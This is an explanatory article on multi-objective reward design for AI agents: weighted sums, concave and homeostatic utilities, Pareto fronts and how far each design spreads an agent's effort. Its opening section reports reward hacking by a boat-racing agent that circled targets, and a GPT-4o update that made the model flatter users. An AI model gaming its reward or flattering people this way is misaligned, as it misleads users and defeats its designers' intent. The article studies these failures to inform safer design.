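# Balancing several objectives with diminishing returns as a limit on extreme optimization

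## The worry about pushing one variable too far, and the proposal to balance

Balancing several objectives with diminishing returns is a way to set the goals of an artificial agent, a program that chooses actions to raise a score. The designer measures several things that matter, such as food stored or harm avoided, passes each measurement through a curve that flattens as the measurement grows, and adds up the results to get the score. A further gain adds little to the score where the agent already has plenty, so the agent tends to shift its effort to whatever lags behind. People who work on AI safety have proposed such schemes to guard against extreme optimization, in which an agent pushes one variable as far as it will go while the other things its designers cared about suffer.

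OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

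That agent had one measure to maximize. A cap on the target count might have stopped the boat from circling, but the score still would not have rewarded reaching the finish line, because balancing can only include quantities that somebody has chosen to measure.

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is a messier case because its models are trained on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger, and it began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It gives an early assessment that the changes together had probably weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.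 The episode is evidence that the relative weight of reward signals matters, but only suggestive evidence that one signal crowded out the rest, because OpenAI combined several changes in the update and did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

### The basic terms

A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after a step, such as 1 point for each target hit. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025), the agent in the standard set-up maximizes a single reward per time step, which amounts to maximizing a linear function of total reward. Under a linear function, the thousandth point counts as much as the first.

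An *objective* is one measured quantity in the agent's score, such as litres of water in a tank. The usual way to combine several objectives is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds the results. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (2021) says that most research either assumes a single objective or assumes that a simple linear combination can handle several, and that this may oversimplify the problem and give poor results.

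A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how good the agent considers it. If the function is *concave*, its graph bends downwards, so each additional unit of a quantity adds less utility than the one before. *Marginal utility* is the utility gained from one more unit at the present level. Here is a concave curve for stored food, with invented numbers.

| Units of food | Utility | Marginal utility of the last unit |
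|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 19 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 1 |

Suppose the same curve applies to drink. An agent with three units of food and one of drink gains 1 from another unit of food and 6 from another unit of drink, so it chooses drink. Four units of food and no drink score 20, while two of each score 32. Under a weighted sum that gives 5 for every unit of either, both combinations score 20, so the agent has no reason to prefer the mixed one.

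The effect of units beyond those in the table matters a good deal. If the fifth unit adds 0.5, the sixth 0.25 and so on, utility approaches 21 but never reaches it. Food is then a *saturating* objective, and every further unit still brings a tiny gain. If the fifth unit adds nothing, or makes the agent sick, food is a *satiable* objective. Some concave curves have no upper limit and keep rising, but more and more slowly.

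A *setpoint* is a target level for a variable, and the score falls as the variable moves further from it in either direction. If the setpoint for body temperature is 37 °C, both 36 °C and 38 °C score lower than 37 °C.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of a setpoint comes from biology. The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard wrote of a *milieu intérieur*, an internal environment that the body holds constant, and Walter Cannon later named the process homeostasis. According to *Homeostasis as the Mechanism of Evolution*, a homeostatic system needs a sensor that detects change in some condition, an effector that can alter that condition, and negative feedback between them. A household thermostat has all three, and physiologists have long used it as an analogy.

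The body may not work as neatly as the analogy suggests. *Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point* disputes that the body holds hemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, at a target level, and describes an alternative in which the level settles where the processes acting on it balance. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* argues similarly about blood calcium and glucose. An engineer can write a setpoint into a program whether or not the body has one, so the dispute doesn't affect the design. It does weaken any argument that setpoints must work for machines because evolution produced them.

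Diminishing marginal utility is the idea from economics that a further unit of a good is usually worth less to its owner than the one before (a first winter coat matters more than a fifth). The idea suits things that have no natural "too much", especially money. It began as a description of people's preferences, so a designer who gives an artificial agent preferences of this kind needs a separate justification for doing so.

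Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher with a psychology degree and experience in software architecture, has done the most to combine the two ideas and bring them into AI safety. In 2017 he published a blog post on homeostasis-based goal structures. In 2018 he published a project proposal on agents that would accept correction and interruption because their goals were homeostatic.

Matthias Rolf of Oxford Brookes University arrived at a similar design in 2020 from robotics and machine learning, by treating rewards as needs. His scheme is called Multi-Objective Reward Exponentials, or MORE. *Getting Priorities Right* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2022) explains the motive using agents that must keep themselves running while they explore. Designers commonly add a reward for curiosity to the agent's other rewards, so enough novelty can outweigh a neglected battery. In one of the paper's examples,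 a drone runs out of power while searching for new charging stations. MORE passes each objective through an exponential curve, so that the least satisfied need at any moment takes priority and the score is high only when the agent meets all its needs in a balanced way. Engineers had already built agents with competing needs, some modelled on hormones, but Al-Husaini and Rolf object that those relied on hand-made equations with no common theory of decision behind them. MORE's single utility function was meant to provide that theory.

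*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a 2021 post that Pihlakas co-authored, contrasts multi-objective reinforcement learning (RL) with "low-impact" AI. Low-impact designs typically give the agent one main objective and a penalty for side effects, whereas the post proposes that a whole range of objectives should constrain one another. In 2023, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas published a set of concave utility functions for cautious decisions among several objectives. Pihlakas traces this work to an earlier project proposal of his own. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, then built small simulated worlds to test learning agents, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested language models on simpler exercises with the same themes.

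### Moderation and balancing

Pihlakas's January 2025 post, *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, is the fullest statement of the reasoning. He begins by objecting that much discussion of AI risk assumes an agent that maximizes some quantity without end, whereas living things mostly keep temperature, hunger and social contact within tolerable ranges, and suffer from too much as well as too little. He asks two separate things of an artificial agent, *moderation* and *balancing*.

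Moderation applies to one objective at a time. The agent keeps a quantity near its target and actively avoids overshooting, because too much is harmful by that objective's own standard, apart from any side effects elsewhere. Eating far past fullness, for example, is bad nutrition. Pihlakas stresses that moderation is stricter than diminishing returns, under which the extra food would still be worth a little. He also thinks it is stricter than "mild optimization", a family of proposals for agents that stop short of the highest possible score.

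Balancing means preferring moderate results on all objectives to extreme results on a few. Twice the normal amount of food does not make up for having nothing to drink, so an agent that balances will leave the food and look for water. An agent can balance without setpoints or upper limits, as long as marginal utility falls fast enough that it has little reason to keep pursuing an objective that is already well supplied.

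An agent can be moderate without balancing several objectives, or the reverse. A thermostat is moderate, but it has nothing to balance because it controls only one variable. A machine that stockpiles a million tonnes each of grain, fuel and medicine keeps the three in balance but is not at all moderate.

In Pihlakas's benchmark paper, homeostasis applies to bounded and biological objectives, and diminishing returns apply to unbounded ones. He counts business goals and instrumental goals (things useful mainly as a means to something else) as unbounded, and money also belongs in this group. Moderation therefore covers only some of what an agent might pursue, and for the rest the proposal relies on concave curves that never turn down.

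### One hundred units and three objectives

A simple example is enough to compare the designs. An agent has 100 units of a general resource, such as hours of work, money or energy, to spend on three objectives, A, B and C. Each unit spent on an objective yields a fixed amount of it, and this yield can differ between objectives. If each unit spent on A yields k, then spending x units produces kx of A. Every yield is 1 unless stated otherwise, so 40 units spent on A produce 40 of A.

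Fixed yields are a simplification. In real work, the first hours on a task often achieve more than the last, and that alone would push an agent to spread its effort, even if it scored itself by a weighted sum. Assuming fixed yields removes this effect, so any spreading must come from how the agent adds up its score, which is what we are examining.

The agent might put all 100 units into A and end with 100, 0 and 0. It might divide them as evenly as whole numbers allow, for 34, 33 and 33. Or it might put 20 into each objective and leave 40 unused, which makes sense only if 20 of each is enough.

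Any such agent has to decide how to divide its effort among A, B and C, and, if it is free to choose, how much to acquire and use in total. That total, summed over all the objectives, is the agent's *total resource demand*. We can't infer it from how an agent spends a fixed budget, because an agent that would stop at 100 units and one that would take 100 million might divide a budget of 100 units in exactly the same way. The difference appears only if we lift the limit and let the agent gather more.

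The two questions can be confused because "concave" may describe either of two curves. One gives the utility of each amount of a single objective, like the curve for food above. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* uses the other, which gives the value of the best outcome an agent could reach with each quantity of resources. The slope of this second curve is the value to the agent of one more unit of resources, used as well as possible. Even if the slope shrinks as resources grow, the agent has a reason to gather more as long as another unit adds more value than the agent loses by gathering it.

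Pihlakas argues that a homeostatic agent will attend to whichever need is most pressing and stop once it has met them all. If asked for 100 paperclips, it will make roughly 100 and then stop looking for improvements. His argument is based on the structure of the goals, and it assumes that every goal has a level that counts as enough. He grants in the same post that some goals will not, such as accumulating money and building guarantees against future risks. He expects such goals to become safer when combined with homeostatic ones.

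## What a weighted sum does with effort

When A, B and C have equal yields and equal weights, an agent with 100 units of effort gets the same total from every split. Suppose instead that each unit of effort yields 1.1 of A but only 1 of B or C, and that every weight is 1. Moving a unit of effort from B or C to A then raises the score by 0.1, no matter how much effort A has already received. The agent therefore puts all 100 units into A and scores 110, compared with about 103 for an even split. It would choose the same split if A's yield were only 0.1 percent higher than that of B and C.

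This is a *corner solution*, an optimum that puts all effort into one objective and none into the others. The effort goes to the objective with the highest weighted yield, which is its weight multiplied by its yield per unit of effort. Adjusting the weights only moves the agent from one corner to another. If the designer lowers A's weight to 0.95, A's weighted yield is 1.045 and it still gets all the effort. At a weight of 0.9, its weighted yield is 0.99 and it gets none. At about 0.909, all three objectives tie, and the agent might happen to choose a balanced split, but any other split of the same effort would score equally well.

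This result depends on fixed yields. If output instead equals yield times the square root of effort, 100 units of effort produce only ten times as much as one unit, and the same weighted sum gives a split of about 38, 31, 31. The hundredth unit spent on A would add less than 0.06, while the first unit spent on B adds 1, so the agent spreads its effort until the last unit spent on each objective adds the same amount. With this curve, the shares are proportional to the squares of the yields, here 1.21, 1 and 1.

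An agent in such a world looks moderate, but its goals haven't changed. If A's yield rises to 10, the split of effort becomes 98, 1, 1. The agent might also avoid diminishing returns, for instance by building a second factory when the first gets crowded. If every new factory works as well as the first, yields are fixed again and the agent goes back to putting all its effort into one objective.

### Which compromises the weights can reach

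If we leave out C and plot the amount of A against the amount of B, each way of spending the budget is a point. The *Pareto front* consists of the points where the agent can't get more of one objective without giving up some of the other. With fixed yields, the front is a straight line. With square-root returns, it bulges outward, towards better results on both objectives. It curves inward if effort has increasing returns, as when a skill becomes useful only after long practice, because half the effort then produces less than half the result.

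A weighted sum gives the same score to all points along a straight line, and the weights set the line's slope. The optimum is the last achievable point the line touches as it slides outward. On a front that bulges outward, this point lies somewhere along the curve and moves when the weights change. On a front that curves inward along its whole length, it is at one of the two ends, whatever the weights.

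"Outward" and "inward" are safer terms for these shapes than "convex" and "concave", which papers use inconsistently. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook that treats objectives as costs to minimize, calls a front "concave" when a weighted sum finds only its extremes. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) maximizes its objectives and uses "concave" for the inward dent, although the graph of a concave function bends the other way. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) calls the same front "concave" in one place and "non-concave" in another.

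Suppose an agent has three options, which produce 10 of A and none of B, none of A and 10 of B, or 4 of each. No option beats another on both objectives, so all three are on the front. But a weighted sum never selects the third. If the weights add up to 1, the third option scores 4, and the better of the two extremes scores at least 5. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such a point *unsupported*, the usual term for a point on the front that is optimal under no choice of weights. A sum of square roots would select it, with a score of 4 against about 3.2 for either extreme.

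Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, used geometry to explain why weights reach every part of the front only when it has the favourable shape, and why evenly spaced weights often produce unevenly spaced compromises even then. In the square-root world with two objectives of equal yield, for example, raising A's weight from a half to three-quarters raises its share of the effort from 50 to 90 percent. In many engineering problems, the front does not have the favourable shape. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the example of deciding by computer where to put material in a structure, a problem in which no combination of weights reaches some parts of the front.

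Missing an unsupported point is sometimes harmless. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two extremes above gets 5 of each objective on average, which is better than 4 of each if only the average over many runs matters. But the coin is useless if the agent needs some of both every time, because each run yields none of one objective.

Learning agents show the same pattern. In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued that scalarization, which reduces several objectives to one number, is fundamentally limited as a way to find Pareto-optimal behaviour. Vamplew also helped to create Deep Sea Treasure, a small simulated world that researchers have used as a test since. A submarine looks for one of ten treasures, and the more valuable ones are further away, so the agent must trade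 treasure against time. The best route to each treasure is on the Pareto front, which curves inward.

In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé trained agents there with eleven different weightings. Using a weighted sum, the agents found two of the ten optimal routes, those to the nearest and the richest treasure. Using Chebyshev scalarization, which scores an action by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, they found eight.

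Shah and Jeewa repeated the comparison, and the weighted sum again found only the two extremes. Chebyshev scalarization found just three routes this time, so its advantage seems to depend a good deal on the training set-up. In a second world with three objectives, where the shape of the front is unknown, the weighted sum found more solutions than Chebyshev did. The weighted sum fails on an inward dent because of geometry, but that doesn't mean any given non-linear score will do better elsewhere.

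In C-MORAL, a more practical case, Gao and colleagues trained language models to edit candidate drug molecules, improving weak properties while preserving good ones. One model started with a success rate of 33.7 percent. Training it on the plain average of the property scores lowered this to 24.2 percent. Training it instead on the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and so is low if any one of them is near zero, raised the success rate to 39.7 percent.

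Gao and colleagues blame the inward dent in the front, but they assert that shape without measuring it. Differences in scale between the properties are another possible cause, because they were put on a common scale only after the switch to the geometric mean. But scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a second training method that standardizes each property before combining them, the plain average did even worse, with 9.5 percent against 37.3 percent for a formula that emphasizes the weakest property.

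### Linear in which units?

There is a serious argument for adding things up linearly, and it goes back to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi was concerned with combining the preferences of several people, but Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to the objectives of an artificial agent as well. It has three conditions:

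- Each objective ranks uncertain prospects consistently, in the sense of the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, so that a prospect's average utility determines its rank.
- The agent's overall ranking is consistent in the same sense.
- If two prospects are equally good by every single objective, they are equally good overall.

The theorem implies that the overall utility is a weighted sum of the separate utilities, plus a constant, with the same weights in every situation. It does not determine what the weights should be.

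"Utility" has a narrow meaning here, because the numbers have to match choices between gambles. In the earlier table for stored food, one unit has a utility of 10 and four units have 20. A coin toss between four units and nothing therefore averages 10, and an agent with these utilities is indifferent between the toss and one unit for certain. These utilities already reflect the falling value of extra food. Adding a similar table for drink gives a plain sum of utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. This sum is linear in utility but concave in food, and two units of each still score higher than four of one.

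Adding a second curve on top of the first can make the agent prefer one of two options that are equally good by every objective it has. Suppose that by one objective a guaranteed utility of 5 is as good as a coin toss between 0 and 10, and that the choice affects no other objective. If the agent takes square roots before adding, the guaranteed option scores about 2.2 and the toss about 1.6, so the agent prefers the guaranteed option. Pitis puts the point the other way round, saying that if the right curve is not a straight line, the numbers that went into it were not utilities in this sense.

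Designers usually start from things they can count rather than from utilities. They take counts such as targets hit in a boat race or steps taken by a submarine and add them with fixed weights. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) cites Harsanyi in support of a fixed linear combination, but with the necessary condition that the utility functions be "correctly specified". Harsanyi's theorem therefore doesn't support adding raw quantities, such as litres of water and kilograms of grain.

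Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify an arbitrary curve either, such as a square root picked because it seems cautious, though a designer may have other good reasons for that choice. Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues argue in *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?* that the ultimate goal is to optimize the user's utility, and that the method should follow from what we know about that utility. On this view, a concave curve is a claim about how much the user values each further unit.

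Convenience may also help explain why weighted sums are so common. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward of this kind can reproduce a multi-objective ranking of all possible policies (rules for choosing actions) only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. A designer might, for example, want the agent to raise whichever objective has the lowest total. The right action then depends on what the agent has collected so far, which the standard reward can't take into account unless the state records it.

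Harsanyi's linear form depends on the parties sharing the same beliefs, according to *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). This matters for a machine that serves several people, but less for one agent with several objectives and one set of beliefs. Differences in how objectives treat time are harder to avoid. Pitis describes an agent that adds the utilities of work and play, where the value of play fades quickly with delay and the value of work fades slowly. Working forever scores 3.0, and playing for one day before working forever scores 3.2, so the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which scores 1.0 and is the worst of the three plans.

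### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods *perfect substitutes* if a fixed amount of one always replaces a unit of the other. Electricity from two power stations is close to this. If one station's electricity is 10 percent cheaper, an agent that buys all of it there (a corner solution) is making the right decision.

Left and right shoes are *complements*, because each is nearly worthless without the other. Suppose one unit of effort makes 1.1 left shoes or 1 right shoe, and the agent has 100 units. If it maximizes a weighted sum with equal weights, it makes 110 left shoes and no pairs, because the 52 pairs it could have made would count as only 104 shoes. Adding the square roots of the two counts instead gives a much better result, about 57 left shoes and 47 right ones. This still wastes some effort on unmatched left shoes, because it favours the shoe that takes less effort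 to make, whereas making equal numbers requires more effort on right shoes than on left. Scoring the number of pairs would solve the problem, but the score would no longer be a sum with one term for each objective.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose use the same example and conclude that linear summation would be adequate only for perfect substitutes. Their conclusion is about right for large decisions, unless the world itself has diminishing returns, but too strict for small ones, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. For the earlier agent with three units of food and one of drink, a weighted sum that uses its marginal utilities as weights, 1 for food and 6 for drink, correctly favors drink for the next unit. With ten units to spend, the same weights lead the agent to buy ten units of drink, although after the second, another drink is worth no more than another unit of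 food.

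## A separate curve for each objective

If the right weights change as the amounts change, an agent needs a way to revise them. Giving each objective its own concave utility curve does this, because the curve's slope, the marginal utility, works like a weight that shrinks as the amount of that objective grows.

### Dividing a fixed budget

In this example, drink follows the earlier table for food, in which successive units add 10, 6, 3 and 1 to utility. A unit of food costs 1 and a unit of drink costs 2. An agent with 7 to spend does best with three units of food and two of drink, for a utility of 35. The third unit of food adds 3 for a cost of 1, and the second unit of drink adds 6 for a cost of 2, so each adds 3 per unit of money spent. If the agent gave up its second unit of drink, it would lose 6, and the extra food it could buy instead would add less than 2.

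The general rule is to spend until marginal utility per unit of cost is equal across all the objectives that receive anything. If it were higher for one objective, the agent could raise its score by moving a little spending there. An objective can receive nothing if its first unit would add no more utility per unit of cost than the last units bought elsewhere. Economists call this rule Gossen's second law, after Hermann Heinrich Gossen (1810–1858). It depends on the curves flattening, because if each unit added more than the one before, an even split could satisfy the same equation and be the worst choice available.

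In the example with 100 units of effort, each extra unit spent on an objective adds utility equal to the objective's yield times its marginal utility. Under a weighted sum these products stay fixed, so all the effort goes to the objective with the highest one. With concave curves, the highest product falls as its objective grows, until it is level with the others.

### How much curvature is enough

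How far the effort spreads depends on how fast marginal utility falls. The simplest family of curves has the same curvature, ρ, at every level. If the amount of an objective grows by 1 percent, its marginal utility falls by about ρ percent. For an amount z, the utility is

u(z) = z^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), or ln z when ρ = 1,

and the marginal utility is z^(−ρ). Economists call this isoelastic utility. Network engineers use the same formula to share bandwidth among users, as *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, and they write α where this text has ρ.

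An objective with yield k that receives x units of effort reaches the amount kx, so its marginal utility is (kx)^(−ρ). One more unit of effort adds k × (kx)^(−ρ) = k^(1−ρ) × x^(−ρ) to utility. The equal-marginal rule requires this gain to be the same for every objective. Solving for x, we find that effort is proportional to k^((1−ρ)/ρ).

The table gives A's share of the effort when B and C both have a yield of 1.

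| Curvature ρ | A's share if its yield is 1.1 | A's share if its yield is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weighted sum) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 54% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 35.5% | 83% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 32.3% | 13.7% |
| very large | 31.3% | 4.8% |

At ρ = 0.01 the score is concave, but the agent still puts nearly everything into A. A curvature of 0.1 keeps the split fairly balanced when one objective has a 10 percent advantage in yield, but has no noticeable effect when the advantage is tenfold. So besides knowing that a designer has used diminishing returns, we need to know how steep they are and how far apart the yields could get, for example if the agent discovered a much more efficient way to produce A.

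(The 35.5 percent differs from the 38 percent that square-root output gave earlier. There the yield multiplied the root of the effort, and here it is under the root.)

With the logarithm, the yield cancels out and each objective gets a third of the effort, however productive A becomes. Above ρ = 1, a higher yield reduces A's share, because A needs less effort to keep level with the others. As ρ grows without bound, the agent equalizes the amounts, so if A's yield is 1.1, the agent ends up with about 34.4 of each. *Fair Prophets* (2026), a study of fair selection, gives an example that agrees with the formula, in which two items are worth 1 and 2 to their respective recipients. Maximizing the plain sum selects only the second item, while the steepest curve gives a weight of 2/3 to the first and 1/3 to the second, so each recipient gets a value of 2/3.

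Low curvature magnifies differences in the designer's weights too. Multiplying an objective's weight by w multiplies its effort relative to the others by w^(1/ρ). At ρ = 0.1, doubling a weight multiplies the relative effort by 1,024. With the logarithm, effort is proportional to the weights, so weights of 3, 1 and 1 divide 100 units of effort into 60, 20 and 20.

These formulas do not include the size of the budget, so an agent of this kind divides 100 million units in the same proportions as 100.

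### Marginal utility as a moving weight

*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this family to train agents from recorded data. It describes marginal utility as an implicit preference weight, which under the logarithm is the reciprocal of the return already accumulated on that objective. This does not necessarily mean that a designer could calculate these weights at the optimum and give them to an ordinary linear agent.

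That fails in our example. With the logarithm and a yield of 1.1 for A, the best amounts are about 36.7, 33.3 and 33.3. The reciprocals of these amounts give A a weight of about 0.909 relative to B and C, and at exactly this weight the linear agent in the previous section was indifferent between all splits. More generally, Kim and colleagues point out that sweeping through fixed weights doesn't usually find the concave optimum. Once they add a penalty for straying from the recorded data, the right fixed weights do lead to the same policy, because the penalty breaks the tie. But someone still has to find those weights, which becomes impractical with many objectives.

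In their small test with three goals in a grid of rooms, an agent that maximized the sum of returns favoured the nearest goal. With the logarithm applied to each return, it earned almost equal returns from all three, and its total return fell only from 0.086 to 0.082. The loss could be much larger if the goals differed more in how hard they are to reach.

### The geometric mean and the p-norm

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so an agent that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of its objectives also maximizes their product and their geometric mean. Doubling one objective therefore makes up for halving another, whatever their sizes. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) gives an equivalent test, known as proportional fairness, which an allocation passes if switching to any other would bring percentage changes that add up to zero or less.

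The geometric mean that Gao and colleagues used for drug molecules therefore has a curvature of 1. They describe it as a continuous approximation of the minimum, but the approximation is somewhat loose. For example, the geometric mean of 1 and 0.25 is 0.5, twice the minimum.

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) combines rewards for language models using a weighted p-norm, which raises each reward to the power p, takes the weighted sum and then takes the p-th root. If p = 1−ρ, it ranks any two sets of positive rewards the same way as the constant-curvature sum, because the final root doesn't change which is better. The p-norm equals the weighted sum at p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p approaches minus infinity, only the worst objective counts.

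Xiong and Singh take the formula from social choice theory, where it follows from a few axioms. One axiom is scale invariance, which means multiplying all the rewards by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. They report that nearly all earlier work on training language models with several rewards used p = 1. Their method handles other values of p by solving a series of weighted-sum problems.

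### Formulas for gains and losses

The constant-curvature family works only for positive amounts. A negative number has no real square root, and the logarithm falls to minus infinity at zero. But a learning agent's objectives often go negative, for instance when a battery drains faster than it charges. Formulas built on the exponential function also work for negative amounts.

Rolf's MORE scores an objective with value x as −e^(−x). Its marginal utility is e^(−x), which falls by 63 percent with each additional unit of x. One more unit matters about 20 times as much at x = −3 as at x = 0, and about a twentieth as much at x = 3. Al-Husaini and Rolf compare the result to a soft minimum, a smooth function in which the lowest value dominates.

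Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas proposed four alternatives in a 2021 workshop paper, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. They wanted curves that respond more strongly to losses than to gains and map zero to zero, so that the agent can compare an action with doing nothing. SEBA treats performance objectives, such as bottles delivered, differently from alignment objectives, which measure violations of a safety requirement and are never above zero.

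| Function | Score for a gain (x above 0) | Score for a loss (x below 0) | Large gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | −e^(−x) | −e^(−x) | approach a ceiling of 0 |
| ELA (exponential loss aversion) | 1 − e^(−x) | 1 − e^(−x) | approach a ceiling of 1 |
| SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion) | ln(1+x) | 1 − e^(−x) | grow logarithmically, with no ceiling |
| LELA (linear-exponential loss aversion) | x + 1 − e^(−x) | x + 1 − e^(−x) | grow almost linearly |
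| SEBA (squared error based alignment), performance | x | x | grow linearly |
| SEBA, alignment | none possible | −x² | none possible |

MORE and ELA differ only by a constant, so they lead to the same choices. To compare the rest, suppose an agent has two objectives at zero and can raise one by letting the other fall to −3. Under a plain sum, the trade is worthwhile if the gain exceeds 3. Under LELA the gain must exceed about 21, and under SFELLA about 194 million. Under ELA no gain is enough, because the loss lowers the total by about 19 and the gain can never raise it by more than 1. Even a fall to −0.7 would be too large for any gain to offset under ELA.

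SFELLA thus has no upper limit, but a serious loss acts almost as a veto. A gain of 4.6 is enough to offset a loss of 1, however. Smith and colleagues chose the logarithm so that the agent would keep pursuing gains, since ELA gives very little weight to any increase above 1.

LELA's slope never falls below 1, and this greatly weakens its balancing of gains. With yields of 1.1, 1 and 1 and 100 units of effort, an agent using LELA spends about 95.4 units on A and 2.3 each on B and C. If the budget grows, all the additional effort goes to A. SFELLA gives an almost even split of 33.4, 33.3 and 33.3 from the same yields, and MORE gives A 31.3, close to the limit for very large ρ. (How these functions fare when agents have to learn is a later subject.)

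SEBA has a different weakness, which is that it tolerates larger violations when they improve performance more. Its alignment measure might be the amount of harm with a minus sign, or the distance from a setpoint. SEBA squares this measure, and the square is flat near zero, so the first small violation adds almost no penalty. If each unit of violation adds g units of performance, the agent's best choice is a violation of g/2, which is half a unit when g is 1 and five units when g is 10. Smith and colleagues show that a very slight violation can be worthwhile if performance improves a lot, and they treat this as part of the design. But because performance counts linearly, the tolerated violation keeps growing with g.

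A designer can also give one objective priority. C-MORE, an extension of MORE, does this by subtracting a constant from that objective before applying the curve. Al-Husaini and Rolf explain that with a constant of 5, the agent must build up 5 on that objective before the others become equally important. Subtracting 5 inside the exponential multiplies the objective's score by e^5, or about 148, so the constant acts as a weight. In a weighted sum, a weight that large would usually make the agent pursue only that objective, but with the curve, the agent balances the objectives as before once it has built up the 5.

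### Corners that survive

An objective can get nothing even when every curve is concave. Suppose an agent scores two objectives by ln(1+x), with weights of 100 and 1, and has 50 units to spend, each of which raises x by 1 for the objective it is spent on. If the agent spends all 50 on the heavily weighted objective, the last unit adds about 100/51, or 1.96, to the total score. The first unit spent on the other objective would add at most 1, so that objective gets nothing unless the budget exceeds 99.

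This happens because the slope of ln(1+x) at zero is finite. The slope of ln x grows without limit as x approaches zero, so with ln x it is always worth putting some effort into each objective. With the same weights, the neglected objective would then get about half a unit out of 50. This is no longer a corner solution, but half a unit may still be too little.

Engineers see this pattern when they divide transmission power among radio channels. TU Berlin's *KKT Conditions and Water-Filling* maximizes a sum of terms like ln(1+x), and the lowest-quality channels get no power. In *Water Filling in Communications*, Gowers, Hill and colleagues write the same problem with a floor height for each channel. The power is distributed like water poured into a container with an uneven bottom, where the deep parts fill first and the high parts stay dry until the water reaches them.

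SFELLA's exponential branch applies below zero, so an objective in this position is neglected only until it falls far enough. In the example above, the agent starts putting resources into the second objective once it falls to about −0.67. Anything that drains over time, such as a battery, will therefore get attention eventually, but an objective that stays at zero, such as a school that nobody builds, will get none.

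Another limit appears when the Pareto front curves inward. Take the front √x + √y = 1, where x and y are the amounts of two objectives. Its ends are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its middle is (0.25, 0.25). The plain sum is 1 at the ends and 0.5 in the middle, so a linear agent picks an end. An agent that adds square roots has no preference, because every point on the front scores exactly 1. An agent that adds logarithms picks the middle.

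With equal weights, the optimum on this front moves from an end to the middle when the curvature ρ rises above 0.5. A front with a deeper dent would need higher curvature, so a designer who doesn't know the front's shape can't be sure that a given curve will reach the compromises inside the dent.

### Why the units matter

With ln(1+x), the agent chooses an end of the same front, which scores 0.69 against 0.45 for the middle. If we measure both objectives in units a hundred times smaller, so that each runs from 0 to 100, the end scores 4.6 and the middle 6.5. The agent now chooses the middle, even though the options themselves are the same.

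This happens because ln(1+x) is almost straight when x is small and close to ln(x) when x is large. Its curvature at x is x/(1+x), which is about 0.01 at x = 0.01, 0.5 at x = 1 and 0.99 at x = 99. The choice of unit therefore determines which part of the curve the agent is on. The exponential functions depend even more strongly on the unit, since the curvature of MORE at a positive x is x.

Changing the unit of only one objective can upset the balance between them. Suppose one unit of effort produces a kilogram of grain or a litre of water. An agent that has one unit of effort and scores kilograms and litres by ln(1+x) divides the effort equally. If the designer records the grain in grams instead, the agent puts 99.95 percent of its effort into grain. With 100 units of effort, the same change moves the split only from 50–50 to about 50.5–49.5, so the problem is worst where resources are scarce.

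Changing units doesn't affect choices under the pure logarithm, because converting kilograms to grams adds ln 1,000 to every option. It does affect them under other members of the constant-curvature family, where recording grain in grams gives it 99.9 percent of the effort at ρ = 0.5 and 3 percent at ρ = 2, at any budget. A weighted sum also depends on units, but the designer can cancel a change of unit by adjusting the weight. Under ln(1+x), a weight outside the curve can't do this, because the new unit moves the bend in the curve. The correction has to go inside the curve, where Smith and colleagues include a scaling factor for each objective. They left the factors at 1 in their experiments and suggested that a person could set them or an agent could learn them.

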